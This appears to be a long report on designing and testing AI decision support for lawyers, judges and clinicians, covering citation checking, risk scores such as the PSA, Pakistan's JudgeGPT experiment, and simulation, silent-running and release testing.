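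The agents' mistakes suggest how a checker should report its results. GPT-5 found 95.2% of misquotations and 83.2% of misdescribed rulings but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Some real cases were missing from the main free database. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 65.9% of these cases as errors, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. A checker should therefore report "not in this database" separately from "does not exist". More than a third of the GPT-5 errors that the researchers analysed went unnoticed because the agent ran out of steps before it reached the citation. The screen should mark such citations as unchecked, because a lawyer will otherwise assume they passed.

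Checking generated text also depends on access to legal databases. People without a lawyer usually have no subscription to Westlaw or Lexis, yet under New York's model rule they certify the same review as lawyers. In Canada, anyone can look up a case in a free public database that covers nearly all court decisions since 2001. A developer whose product serves people without lawyers in the United States could include access to a fuller database, so that they are able to verify the text when instructed to.

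**Marks on unsupported statements** require software to judge whether a source backs a claim. Demir and Canbaz tested models on 3,396 short claims about New York Court of Appeals decisions, giving them the full text of the decision each time. On average, the models wrongly accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted, but 15.4% of those that were merely absent from it. This weakness is serious because an LLM's unsupported statements often fit the case well and contradict nothing in it.

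The models varied widely around this average. Llama 3.3 accepted 48.8% of the claims that weren't in the decision, while Gemini 3 Flash accepted only 3.7%. But Gemini 3 Flash also seems to have written the test claims, which may have given it an advantage. Some of the errors were harmless. For example, one decision cited a traffic law only by its number, and models often accepted a claim that correctly described the offence in plain English. Few lawyers would object to this, but the benchmark counts it as a mistake because the description isn't in the decision.

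Since the models miss some unsupported claims, the software shouldn't put a tick beside claims it considers supported. It can instead show the passage it relied on and let the lawyer judge. A second model would help somewhat. Only eight claims misled all seven models, but 290 misled at least three.

### Finding what is missing

Omissions are easier to find when the text summarises a limited set of documents. Suppose an LLM writes the discharge summary for a patient who spent nine days in hospital, and leaves out that the doctors stopped her blood thinner because of bleeding. Her family doctor, seeing no sign of the omission, may restart the drug. Software can compare the summary with the hospital record and list every drug that the doctors started, stopped or changed but the summary doesn't mention. The hospital doctor then reviews a few items instead of rereading the whole record. Software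 can also copy allergies and pending test results straight from the record into the summary, without an LLM.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that doctors still review AI-written summaries because patients' safety is at stake, and that the threat of sanctions keeps lawyers checking. The growth of Charlotin's database shows that this threat often fails to make lawyers check. It is harder to tell whether doctors check, because a family doctor usually just acts on the summary, while an opposing lawyer has good reason to look up a suspicious citation.

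Lawyers also summarise limited sets of documents, such as a contract or a witness's testimony. Swoopes and colleagues showed lawyers a prototype that suits this task. It greys out less important words instead of deleting them, so a lawyer can notice when the software has chosen badly what to emphasise. This matters in law, where replacing "shall" with "will" can change what a clause means. However, skimming a greyed text takes longer than reading a short summary.

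Legal research has no such limited record to compare the draft with, so the best available tool is a separate search. The software should run this search from the legal question and the facts, without using the draft, because an LLM given an earlier answer tends to repeat it. It then lists relevant cases that the draft doesn't cite, starting with decisions that bind the judge. The opponent's brief is another useful source of cases, since the opponent has a reason to find whatever the draft left out.

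Comparing two searches also gives a rough estimate of how many relevant cases both missed. Suppose the first finds 20 relevant cases and the second finds 18, with 15 in common. The second search found 15 of the first one's 20 cases, or 75%. If it found 75% of all relevant cases, there are 18 ÷ 0.75 = 24 in total. The two searches together found 23, so about one is still missing. This assumes the searches are independent. If both use the same database or model, they will tend to miss the same cases, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also can't show whether the missing case is minor or would decide the dispute.

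A separate search therefore reduces the risk of an omission but can't rule it out. A firm can measure the reduction by taking old disputes in which the court's decision names the controlling case, removing that case from the draft, and comparing how often lawyers find it with and without the search. The list of search results also has to be short, because lawyers will soon stop reading a list of 60 loosely related cases and may miss the controlling case even when the search has found it.

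## Designing for judges

A judge who uses an LLM for research has the same trouble checking its output as a lawyer does, but she also decides the case. Courts differ from hospitals and law firms in ways that affect how decision support should work.

Neither the government nor a senior colleague may tell a judge how to decide a case, except through an appeal, so it matters who controls her software. She has to give her own reasons in public. The parties have a right to see and answer whatever influences her decision. Courts also can't learn whether the defendants they detained would have come back for their hearings. This is the "selective labels problem", which D’Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. The data for evaluating a new system come from the same decisions the system is supposed to improve.

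### How a score becomes a recommendation

Most risk assessment instruments are simple formulas. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges in criminal cases, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) could identify only one instrument in use that relies on machine learning.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent US instrument, uses a defendant's age and criminal history but not race or gender. As Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) describe in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the PSA produces a six-level score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A separate formula combines these scores with local policy, such as the county's resources and how much risk it tolerates. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the formula recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.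 The same defendant could therefore get different recommendations in two counties. A judge who sees only the words "cash bail" can't tell how much of the recommendation comes from the defendant's risk scores and how much from county policy.

A label such as "high risk" can hide a low probability. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 defendants would be arrested for a violent crime if released. An instrument flags 160 defendants as high risk, and 20 of those 160 would be arrested. Their risk is 12.5%, about three and a half times the 3.6% risk of the other defendants (30 of 840). Yet seven out of eight people with the label would not be arrested. A judge who reads "high risk" may well imagine a probability closer to 50%. An accuracy figure wouldn't correct this impression. The instrument classifies 830 of the 1,000 defendants correctly, but one that never flagged anybody would classify 950 correctly.

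The cut-off determines how likely an arrest has to be before the label appears. Like an alert threshold, it can't be set from statistics alone. For every person in the flagged group who would be arrested for a violent crime if released, seven would not. Jailing the whole group is therefore justified only if failing to prevent a violent crime is at least seven times as bad as jailing someone needlessly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that strict and lenient judges weigh these two errors differently.

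A recommendation with a built-in cut-off makes part of the judge's decision for her. It would be better if courts set the cut-off in public and the screen showed a frequency instead of a label. For example, it could show "Of 80 past defendants with this flag, 10 were arrested for a violent crime and 70 were not."

The scores are only moderately accurate. Accuracy is often measured as the chance that someone who reoffends has a higher score than someone who doesn't, where 50% is no better than guessing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments in which this figure ranged from 64% to 73%. Studies of reoffending usually count arrests or convictions, which depend partly on where police patrol. Missed court dates are a more reliable outcome because courts record them directly.

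### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA in what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the first randomised field trial of a risk score's effect on judges' decisions. The trial covered 1,891 cases in Dane County. The judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in a random half of the cases, but the researchers computed the recommendation for every case.

| | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
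|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

Showing judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) slightly changed who had to pay bail but hardly changed how many people did. Decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases even when the judge hadn't seen it, and showing it raised agreement by only about six percentage points, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges followed the PSA, but that figure matches the cases in which the judge hadn't seen it.

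Random assignment also let the researchers get around the selective labels problem. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Without the score, the judge releases 700 without bail, of whom 600 return to court and 100 don't. With the score, she also releases 700, but 620 return and 80 don't. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 300 in each group would have returned without bail. But because the groups were assigned at random, about the same number of people in each, N, would return if released without bail. The judge therefore wrongly required bail from N − 600 people without the score and N − 620 with it. The score prevents 20 of these mistakes and 20 wrongful releases, for a total of 40, whatever N is.

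In the trial, the PSA did not significantly change the number of mistakes of either kind. Always following its recommendations would have led to more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime than the judge made, mainly because it would have needlessly required cash bail from more people. The judge's frequent rejection of the PSA's advice therefore looks more like good judgement than stubbornness.

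The trial covered one instrument in one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the data as interim. Only 5% of defendants had a new violent offence, so the trial could have missed a one-percentage-point change in that rate.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also conclude that AI advice has had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which courts that used risk instruments had 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. They also cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which a risk instrument's influence declined over time, and argue that such findings should ease fears of automation bias. Their argument is reasonable for scores, which judges can easily ignore, but less reassuring for LLMs, which can write text that a judge may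 sign.

### Race and selective adherence

Leaving race out of a formula doesn't ensure that its errors fall equally on different groups. Suppose that police rearrest 300 of 1,000 defendants in one group and 150 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, the instrument flags 60% of the people who are rearrested, and half of those it flags are rearrested, so the label means the same thing in both. But among people who are not rearrested, the instrument flags 180 of 700 in the first group (26%) and 90 of 850 in the second (11%). Making these rates equal would require a different cut-off for each group, and "high risk" would then stand for a different probability in each. When rearrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect instrument can't both keep the label's meaning the same and have equal error rates across groups.

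A judge mainly needs a risk label to mean the same thing for everyone. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has more reason to care how often the instrument wrongly flags people like him. If heavier policing explains part of one group's higher arrest rate, the label also overstates how much more crime that group commits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 11 studies that found pretrial instruments about equally accurate across racial groups, although three of the studies found lower accuracy for defendants of colour. Those studies mostly tested whether the label means the same thing in each group. Courts should also ask developers what share of the defendants who would stay out of trouble are wrongly flagged in each group.

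Judges can also introduce unequal treatment through selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits their existing beliefs about a group of people and rejecting it when it doesn't. In the Virginia study, when judges departed from the instrument's advice, they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences, while their departures related to age, marital status and employment tended to be lenient.

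Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that racial bias may explain the longer sentences. Alternatively, the judges may have had information about the offence that the instrument lacked and that happened to correlate with race. Sentences also serve purposes other than preventing reoffending, such as punishment, so a judge who departs from a risk score isn't necessarily misjudging the risk.

A study of 62 bail judges suggests that overriding advice can reflect either good or bad judgement. The judges who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. The judges who did worse jailed more people with out-of-state addresses, although an address is a weak predictor of whether someone will misbehave before trial. In the Dane County trial, the PSA had no significant effect on errors for any racial group, so the results don't settle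 which explanation applies elsewhere.

Courts should still let judges override the advice, because some judges improve on it. They can record each override, whether harsher or more lenient than the advice, and check whether judges treat similar cases differently by race. One judge may have too few cases for a reliable comparison, but a whole court may have enough. Courts could also show judges their own patterns in confidence. As in hospitals, these records should stay out of performance reviews.

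### The JudgeGPT experiment in Pakistan

Pakistan's trial courts hold 82% of the country's 2.26 million pending cases. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment there in which 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, volunteered from 118 district courts. The researchers and Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's now outdated GPT-4 models. For each question, it searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, gives the ten best-matching passages to the model, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

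The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups.

| Group | Judges | Average logins above control | Average prompts above control |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training in how to use it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only (control) | 182 | – | – |

The targeted training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the output against its sources. Judges who took this training used JudgeGPT far more than those who got it with only the general course. They also made more requests to improve or summarise text and asked fewer open-ended legal questions, where LLMs are more likely to invent something and checking takes longer.

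**Delegation.** Nearly 60% of judges' prompts to JudgeGPT asked for information. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have settled the outcome and asked JudgeGPT to write or edit the text. Another fifth left the substance to JudgeGPT, for example by asking which decision was right or requesting an order with little input from the judge. According to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), training lowered the proportion of inappropriate delegation.

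However, the number of such requests almost certainly rose. Judges with targeted training wrote nearly all of the prompts, so the one-fifth figure mostly describes them. They wrote about 42 delegating prompts per judge, while judges with the general course wrote only 25 prompts of any kind. A court that introduces such training should track the number of delegated decisions as well as their share.

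**Case resolution.** The researchers estimate that a district where about 20% of judges got JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024 resolved 1,848 more cases that year than it otherwise would have, equal to 6.3% of the average district's total. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases did not rise.

The researchers made this estimate by comparing districts with different shares of early-trained judges, not by comparing the three groups, because Pakistan publishes court statistics by district rather than by judge. The statistics end before the general courses began in February 2025, so they can't show whether JudgeGPT would have sped up the courts without targeted training.

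The increase also seems too large for the amount of use. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each would have resolved about 30% more cases. For an average judge, who decides 115 cases a month, that is roughly 35 more a month, yet trained judges sent the tool only about five prompts a week. JudgeGPT may well have helped, but other changes in those districts probably contributed. The comparison could also understate the benefit. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Courts of Tomorrow Experimental Design* (2024), the first wave's control judges were due to get access in September 2024, before the year's statistics were complete.

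Mehmood and colleagues collected about 4,000 opinions that judges submitted through the courses. They used a GPT model to compare the quality of opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. The model rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's ratings 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. The researchers found no increase in biased language about gender or religion, though a biased decision can be written in neutral language.

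The experiment did not measure whether the decisions were right. Counting reversals would be an imperfect way to check, because higher courts may take years to reverse a ruling and a litigant with a good case may not be able to afford an appeal. The results also don't show how often judges opened the footnotes or caught a false answer, or what litigants thought of the tool.

### Withdrawn rulings and limits on delegation

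In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors. Julien Neals's opinion in a shareholder lawsuit in New Jersey included false quotations, and Henry Wingate's order blocking a Mississippi law on diversity programmes in schools named people who weren't parties to the case. That October, the judges wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern for Neals had used ChatGPT and a law clerk for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both drafts had become public before the usual review.

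In both cases, lawyers for the parties pointed out the errors. Because someone other than the judge had used the AI, a warning on the judge's screen would not have helped. Drafting software could instead mark every AI-generated passage until a named person has checked it, and the court's filing system could reject any document that still has marks.

Rules on what judges may delegate to AI are mostly general. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, issued in July 2025, cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. According to IPRI (2025), a Pakistani policy institute, Pakistan's Supreme Court endorsed AI in March 2025 as a way to reduce backlogs but ruled that it must support judges and not replace them. The court also called for guidelines on permissible uses, according to CW Pakistan, a technology news site. Both principles leave unclear whether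 a judge may ask AI to draft her reasons.

California considered a stricter rule for judges than its existing standard. Under that standard, in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), judges should take reasonable steps to verify AI output and consider whether to disclose its use. The standard doesn't mention delegation. The June 2026 version of a bill, SB 574, would have required judges to disclose whether they or their staff had relied on generative AI in researching or drafting a ruling. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) describes an agreement to replace this duty with a review of the existing standard every two years. The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), requires the Judicial Council to "publicly revisit" the standard but sets no timetable.

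The law is much stricter with arbitrators, the private decision-makers whom parties can use instead of a court. Arbitrators may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. If they want to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record, they must first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment.

SB 574 also requires lawyers who use generative AI to disclose this to the court for every document they submit. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*. The parties have no matching right to know when a California judge has used AI.

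The best defence of this difference is that judges' deliberations are confidential, and litigants don't learn what a law clerk contributed either. This defence is convincing if the AI only improves the judge's wording, but much less so if it supplies a fact or legal argument that neither side raised, because the parties then lose the chance to answer it.

### Design choices for courts

**Neutral summaries.** The software should summarise each side's case from that side's own filings and link every point to the page it comes from. Developers can test for slant by swapping the parties' names and the order of their briefs. If the summary then favours the other side, the software is adding slant. In longer cases, the court could send the summary to both parties and give them a few days to point out omissions. This takes time, but the parties know their own arguments best and have a strong reason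 to look for gaps.

**The software should not propose an outcome by default.** The judge should record a provisional outcome and her main reasons before it drafts anything, since wrong AI support did more harm in Agudo and colleagues' experiment when participants saw it before making their own judgment. An LLM can still write persuasive reasons for a wrong decision, so the draft should include the best argument for the losing side and the passages that support it. Nobody seems to have tested this combination with judges. A risk assessment instrument can likewise show the frequencies and the facts behind the score without recommending for or against bail.

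How much a judge tells the parties about using AI should depend on how the AI could have affected the decision. Telling them about every grammar correction would make the information they need harder to find.

| Use of AI | What the parties should get |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar in the judge's own text | A general notice on the court's website |
| Summarising the filings | The summary, with a chance to correct it |
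| Finding a case or fact that neither side raised | The material itself, with time to answer before the ruling |
| Scoring a defendant's risk | The score, the facts behind it and the cut-off, before the hearing |
| Drafting the reasons | A statement in the ruling that AI helped to draft it and that the judge decided the outcome first |

A court needs to keep the judge's prompts and any hidden instructions, in addition to what any decision support system should log. JudgeGPT has instructions that judges can't see or edit. Whoever controls these instructions could change the advice given to more than a thousand judges at once, so the judiciary should control and publish the instructions.

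The record can also threaten judges' independence. A ministry that could read the prompts might learn that a judge was thinking of releasing a critic of the government. The court should therefore hold the record and keep the ministry and the vendor from seeing it. An appeal court could inspect the relevant part privately when a party has good grounds to suspect that AI improperly influenced the ruling. Judges who distrust these protections may switch to a public chatbot that leaves no record with the court. In Pakistan, 55% of the control group said they used generative AI frequently, although they had no access to JudgeGPT.

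### When the software should not suggest an outcome

Some decisions may be unsuitable for AI advice however well the software performs. A judge deciding whether a child should live with his mother or father has to weigh values as well as facts, and nobody will ever see how the other choice would have turned out. The parents also have a claim to a decision from someone who has listened to them and whom they could have persuaded. If software proposes an answer before the hearing, they may reasonably suspect that the hearing is a formality. For such cases, a court could set the software to give no score, proposed outcome or draft reasons.

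One reply is that delay also does harm. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. A custody ruling that takes three years may be useless, however carefully the judge considered it.

Human judges are also inconsistent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on asylum cases in which outcomes varied enormously between judges, even though cases were randomly assigned. In a study of bail decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. Their simulations suggested that an algorithm could reduce pretrial crime, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Keeping software out of a decision therefore still leaves people exposed to human error.

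Judges' inconsistency is a weaker argument for decision support than these figures suggest. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated their own machine learning model, whereas the instrument in the Dane County trial would have done worse than the judge. Consistency is also harmful if the advice is wrong, because judges who all use the same software may all make the same mistake. When a judge misreads a law on her own, her colleagues may still read it correctly, and an appeal court can see the conflict.

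The backlog is a good reason to use AI, but not necessarily to let it propose outcomes. AI can save judges time by summarising files, improving text and writing up decisions they have already made. Targeted training in Pakistan increased the use of JudgeGPT for summarising files and improving text. A court can turn off proposed outcomes in custody cases and still use AI for all three tasks.

Parties can also agree to let AI make more of the decision. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a report that the American Arbitration Association offers parties in construction disputes the option of an "AI Arbitrator" built on more than 1,500 past decisions. Two building companies with lawyers can make that choice freely, but a defendant in jail can't if the alternative to an AI ruling today is waiting three months for a judge.

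## Testing with real users before and after release

After a hospital or court decides what its software will show and when, it still has to find out whether its own staff catch the software's mistakes. Published experiments are a poor guide, since most of those Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices. The organisation therefore needs to run its own tests, starting with cheap ones that can't hurt anyone.

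### The order of tests

| Test | Who takes part | What it can show | What stops the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough | Five to eight users, with a researcher beside them | Whether users understand the screen | Users still misread the advice after a redesign |
| Simulation with seeded errors | 30 to 60 users, including junior and night staff | Whether users catch wrong advice in the time they normally have | Users make more serious mistakes with the system than without it |
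| Silent running | Reviewers, who compare the hidden output with what turns out to be correct | Whether the system works on local cases | Too many errors in any group of cases, with no cause that anyone can fix |
| Limited release | One ward, team or courtroom | Whether the system fits into daily work | The system contributes to serious harm, or users work around it |
| Randomised comparison | Many users or wards, assigned by chance | Whether the system improves decisions or outcomes | More harm than in the comparison group, or too little benefit to justify the cost |
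| Monitoring | All users, and reviewers who check samples | Whether the benefit lasts | A measure crosses a limit set in advance |

In a walkthrough, users work through a few cases and say aloud what they think each item on the screen means. If a third of users would misread a label, there is an 87% chance that at least one of five participants will misread it. A walkthrough can't show how carefully people read when nobody is asking them questions.

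Some plans, including the one in *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, put silent running before any test with users. Starting with a simulation is cheaper, because the team can discover a bad design before connecting the software to live records. But the first simulation may have to use invented errors. If silent running then reveals different kinds of errors, the team should repeat the simulation with those.

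### A simulated intensive care ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation that other teams could copy. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians took part one at a time, in a room with a mannequin, a working bedside monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI recommendation, and the physician could change the doses.

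The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. For each physician, four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a steep increase in the vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Specialists who didn't take part checked that the cases were believable. The first recommendation was always safe, so physicians could get used to the room and gain some trust in the system. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind.

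The researchers recorded the doses before and after the advice, each physician's confidence, and whether she wanted a senior colleague's opinion. They also asked whether she would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation. This question separates advice that a physician merely disagrees with from advice that she considers dangerous. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the physicians looked.

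Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe ones, but that includes cases where physicians only asked for a senior opinion. The 29% excludes those cases, so comparing it with the 92% exaggerates how well physicians told safe advice from unsafe. The nurse persuaded two of the 38 physicians, both junior, to let an unsafe dose through. Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at its explanations or go back to the chart and monitor.

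If 1% of a real system's recommendations were unsafe and physicians behaved as they did in the simulation, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop eight of the ten unsafe ones and about 287 of the 990 safe ones. Many of those 287 decisions might be reasonable, because experts disagree about doses in sepsis, but ward staff would need time to deal with them.

Physicians may catch fewer errors on a real ward than in the simulation. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge could have made them easier to stop, and nobody was under time pressure. A hospital that copies the simulation should add subtler errors, interruptions and a time limit.

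### How many users a test needs

A careful doctor catches most seeded errors and a hurried one catches few, so ten answers from one doctor tell testers less than one answer from each of ten doctors. To correct for this, testers divide the total number of answers by

1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of seeded errors that each user sees, and r is the within-user correlation, which measures how alike one user's answers are. If r is 0, one user's answers are no more alike than answers from different users, so the divisor is 1 and every answer counts in full. If r is 1, each user catches either all of the errors or none, so the divisor is m and each user's m answers count as one.

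Suppose 30 users each see ten seeded errors, giving 300 answers, and r is 0.2. The divisor is 1 + (9 × 0.2) = 2.8, so the 300 answers are equivalent to about 107 independent ones. If users catch 60% of the errors, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 107), or about nine percentage points. If 60 users each see five errors instead, there are still 300 answers, but the divisor falls to 1.8. The answers are then equivalent to about 167 independent ones, and the margin falls to about seven points.

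Showing each user more errors can't make up for having too few users. However many errors the 30 users see, their answers carry no more information than 30 ÷ 0.2 = 150 independent answers, which leaves a margin of error of about eight points. The correction also makes the dosing test suggested earlier less precise. In that test, two groups of 30 doctors each saw four seeded errors. With the same r, the 120 answers in each group are equivalent to only 75 independent answers, so chance alone could produce a gap of about 13 points instead of ten.

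Testers can estimate r from a small pilot. They should also draw the errors from a large pool and give different users different ones. If everyone sees the same five errors, the catch rate may depend more on which five were chosen than on the users.

### From silent running to a trial

Silent running, or shadow mode, hides the system's output from users. The developer also leaves the software unchanged, or "frozen", as *STEP* (2026) explains for such trials in pathology.

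*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports a silent run of a model that uses ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys have a blockage that needs surgery. On past images, the model had a 90% chance of rating a blocked kidney above an unblocked one. In the silent run, this fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney as blocked at the chosen cut-off.

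The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right side. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The model had been trained on JPEG images, and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the figure to 85%, and after retraining, the model reached 91% in a second silent run. A simulation using the old images would have missed the problem.

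Most silent trials reveal little about users. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them, most of which reported technical accuracy. Far fewer checked the output against what was wrong with the patient. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes how a team in Singapore included users. Five nurses and five junior doctors in a clinic that prepares patients for surgery made their decisions as usual before putting their questions to the chatbot. A hospital that copies this needs a rule for what happens when the chatbot's answer exposes a mistake in a decision already made. The doctor should be free to correct the mistake, and the team should record the correction.

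A limited release is the last chance to change the design freely. Korom and colleagues allowed an induction period for such changes before they began measuring AI Consult's effects. In law, the New York State Unified Court System (2026) reports a completed pilot of Microsoft's Copilot Chat among court employees who aren't judges. Such a pilot limits the damage a bad tool can do, but can't show how judges would use the tool.

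In the randomised comparison, testers should assign users or wards rather than patients, because a doctor who learns something from the advice on one patient will apply it to the next. The formula for seeded errors applies too, with m as the number of patients per doctor. With 100 patients per doctor, an r of only 0.01 makes the divisor 1.99, so the trial needs about twice as many patients. Testers should also choose the main outcome carefully, since AI Consult improved treatment plans without a clear benefit to patients.

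Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, object that conventional trials take so long that the model may be outdated by the end. They propose trials that can replace one version with another under rules set in advance, and they would let low-risk models that others have already validated skip the trial. Their objection is a good argument for faster trials, but not for relying on monitoring alone, because, as they point out, monitoring has no comparison group and can't show what would have happened without the system. A hospital that plans to install the system everywhere can release it to wards in random order and use the wards still waiting as the comparison.

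### What early studies should report

DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting the first small studies in which a system's advice affects real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten that apply to most studies. Many of the AI items concern users and how they work with the system:

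- who the users were, how the researchers recruited them and what training they had
- which version of the system they used, what it showed them and when
- how often they used it, when they departed from its advice and why
- what errors and harm occurred, and how the researchers looked for them
- what the developers changed during the study, and what happened afterwards
- how easy the system was to use, and how users' performance changed with practice.

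The guideline doesn't require a comparison group, because such small studies can rarely show whether a system improves outcomes. It also leaves out users' trust and whether they can interpret the output, because the experts knew of no accepted way to measure either. It governs only what researchers report, so a team that never studied how users learn can comply by saying so and giving a reason.

Researchers often leave out the AI-specific items in the reporting guideline. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, checked 19 studies of software for this eye disease and found that the studies reported 84.7% of the general items but only 30.3% of the AI items. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because at least nine of the studies came out before the guideline. Several also seem to have tested only a model's accuracy, so they had no users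 to describe.

Law seems to have no equivalent. The closest documents are for institutions that introduce AI, not for researchers who report on it. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* has appendices on monitoring and on systems already in use. *Exploring AI at High Risk Legal Institutions* covers the steps from a feasibility study and risk assessment to a pilot. *Responsible by design*, a training session by the National Center for State Courts, recommends testing public-facing court tools before and after launch.

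Legal benchmarks don't fill the gap either. Williams points out that LegalBench, for example, tests whether a model can identify a type of contract clause, while lawyers need to know how often a tool fails on the briefs and memos they write. Courts could adapt DECIDE-AI to cover litigants instead of patients. Most of its items, such as the software version and users' reasons for disagreeing, would need little change.

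### The release decision

A release table lists the results next to pass marks that the organisation chose beforehand. Suppose 60 doctors test a system in a simulation and perform, on average, like the first doctor in the earlier reliance example. The pass marks here are illustrative.

| Measure | Without the system | With the system | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 75% | 83% | At least 3 points higher | Pass |
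| Relative AI reliance (switching to right advice) | – | 0.70 | At least 0.60 | Pass |
| Relative self-reliance (resisting wrong advice) | – | 0.60 | At least 0.75 | Fail |
| Median time per case | 4 min | 4 min 20 s | At most 30 s longer | Pass |
| Workload, out of 100 | 48 | 50 | At most 5 points higher | Pass |
| Right decisions in the patient group with the worst change | 74% | 70% | No group does worse | Fail |
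| Users who can state who is responsible for what | – | 48 of 60 | At least 54 of 60 | Fail |

A hospital should require a pass in every row before releasing a system. Looking only at accuracy would lead it to release this one, and averaging the rows would let saved time make up for missed diagnoses.

The self-reliance result is less precise than you would expect from the number of seeded errors. If each doctor saw five errors, there were 300 in total, but the measure counts only the roughly 225 where the doctor's first judgment was right. With an r of 0.2, the margin of error is about eight points. A score of 0.60 is therefore a clear failure, but 0.78 would be too close to the pass mark to be a clear pass.

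Courts should report results by litigant group, such as people without a lawyer or people who need an interpreter. NCSC's *Principles and Practices for AI in State Courts* (2025) calls for ongoing evaluation of how AI affects different communities. If a group has too few cases, the court should mark its result "unknown" instead of "pass", and can keep the system switched off for that group until it has more data.

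*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that papers often discuss accountability but rarely evaluate it. The hospital can test whether users know who is responsible by giving them a few short cases. In one, the software might recommend a wrong dose because it used an outdated patient weight that the screen didn't show. Users then say who is responsible for the mistake under the hospital's policy. If many answer wrongly, the policy itself may be unclear, and rewriting it costs far less than redesigning the software.

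### Monitoring after release

A system that passes every test can still get worse when its patients, users or software change. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes that monitoring under Article 72 of the Act cover calibration, error rates, results by subgroup and how often physicians override the advice. Little research has examined how well such monitoring works. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found only 18 relevant studies, and few of those monitored a system in live use.

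A hospital should break down acceptance and override rates by type of case and by hour. Reported concerns can reveal problems nobody thought to measure, such as advice that arrives after the patient has left. But a fall in reports may mean users have given up on getting a reply.

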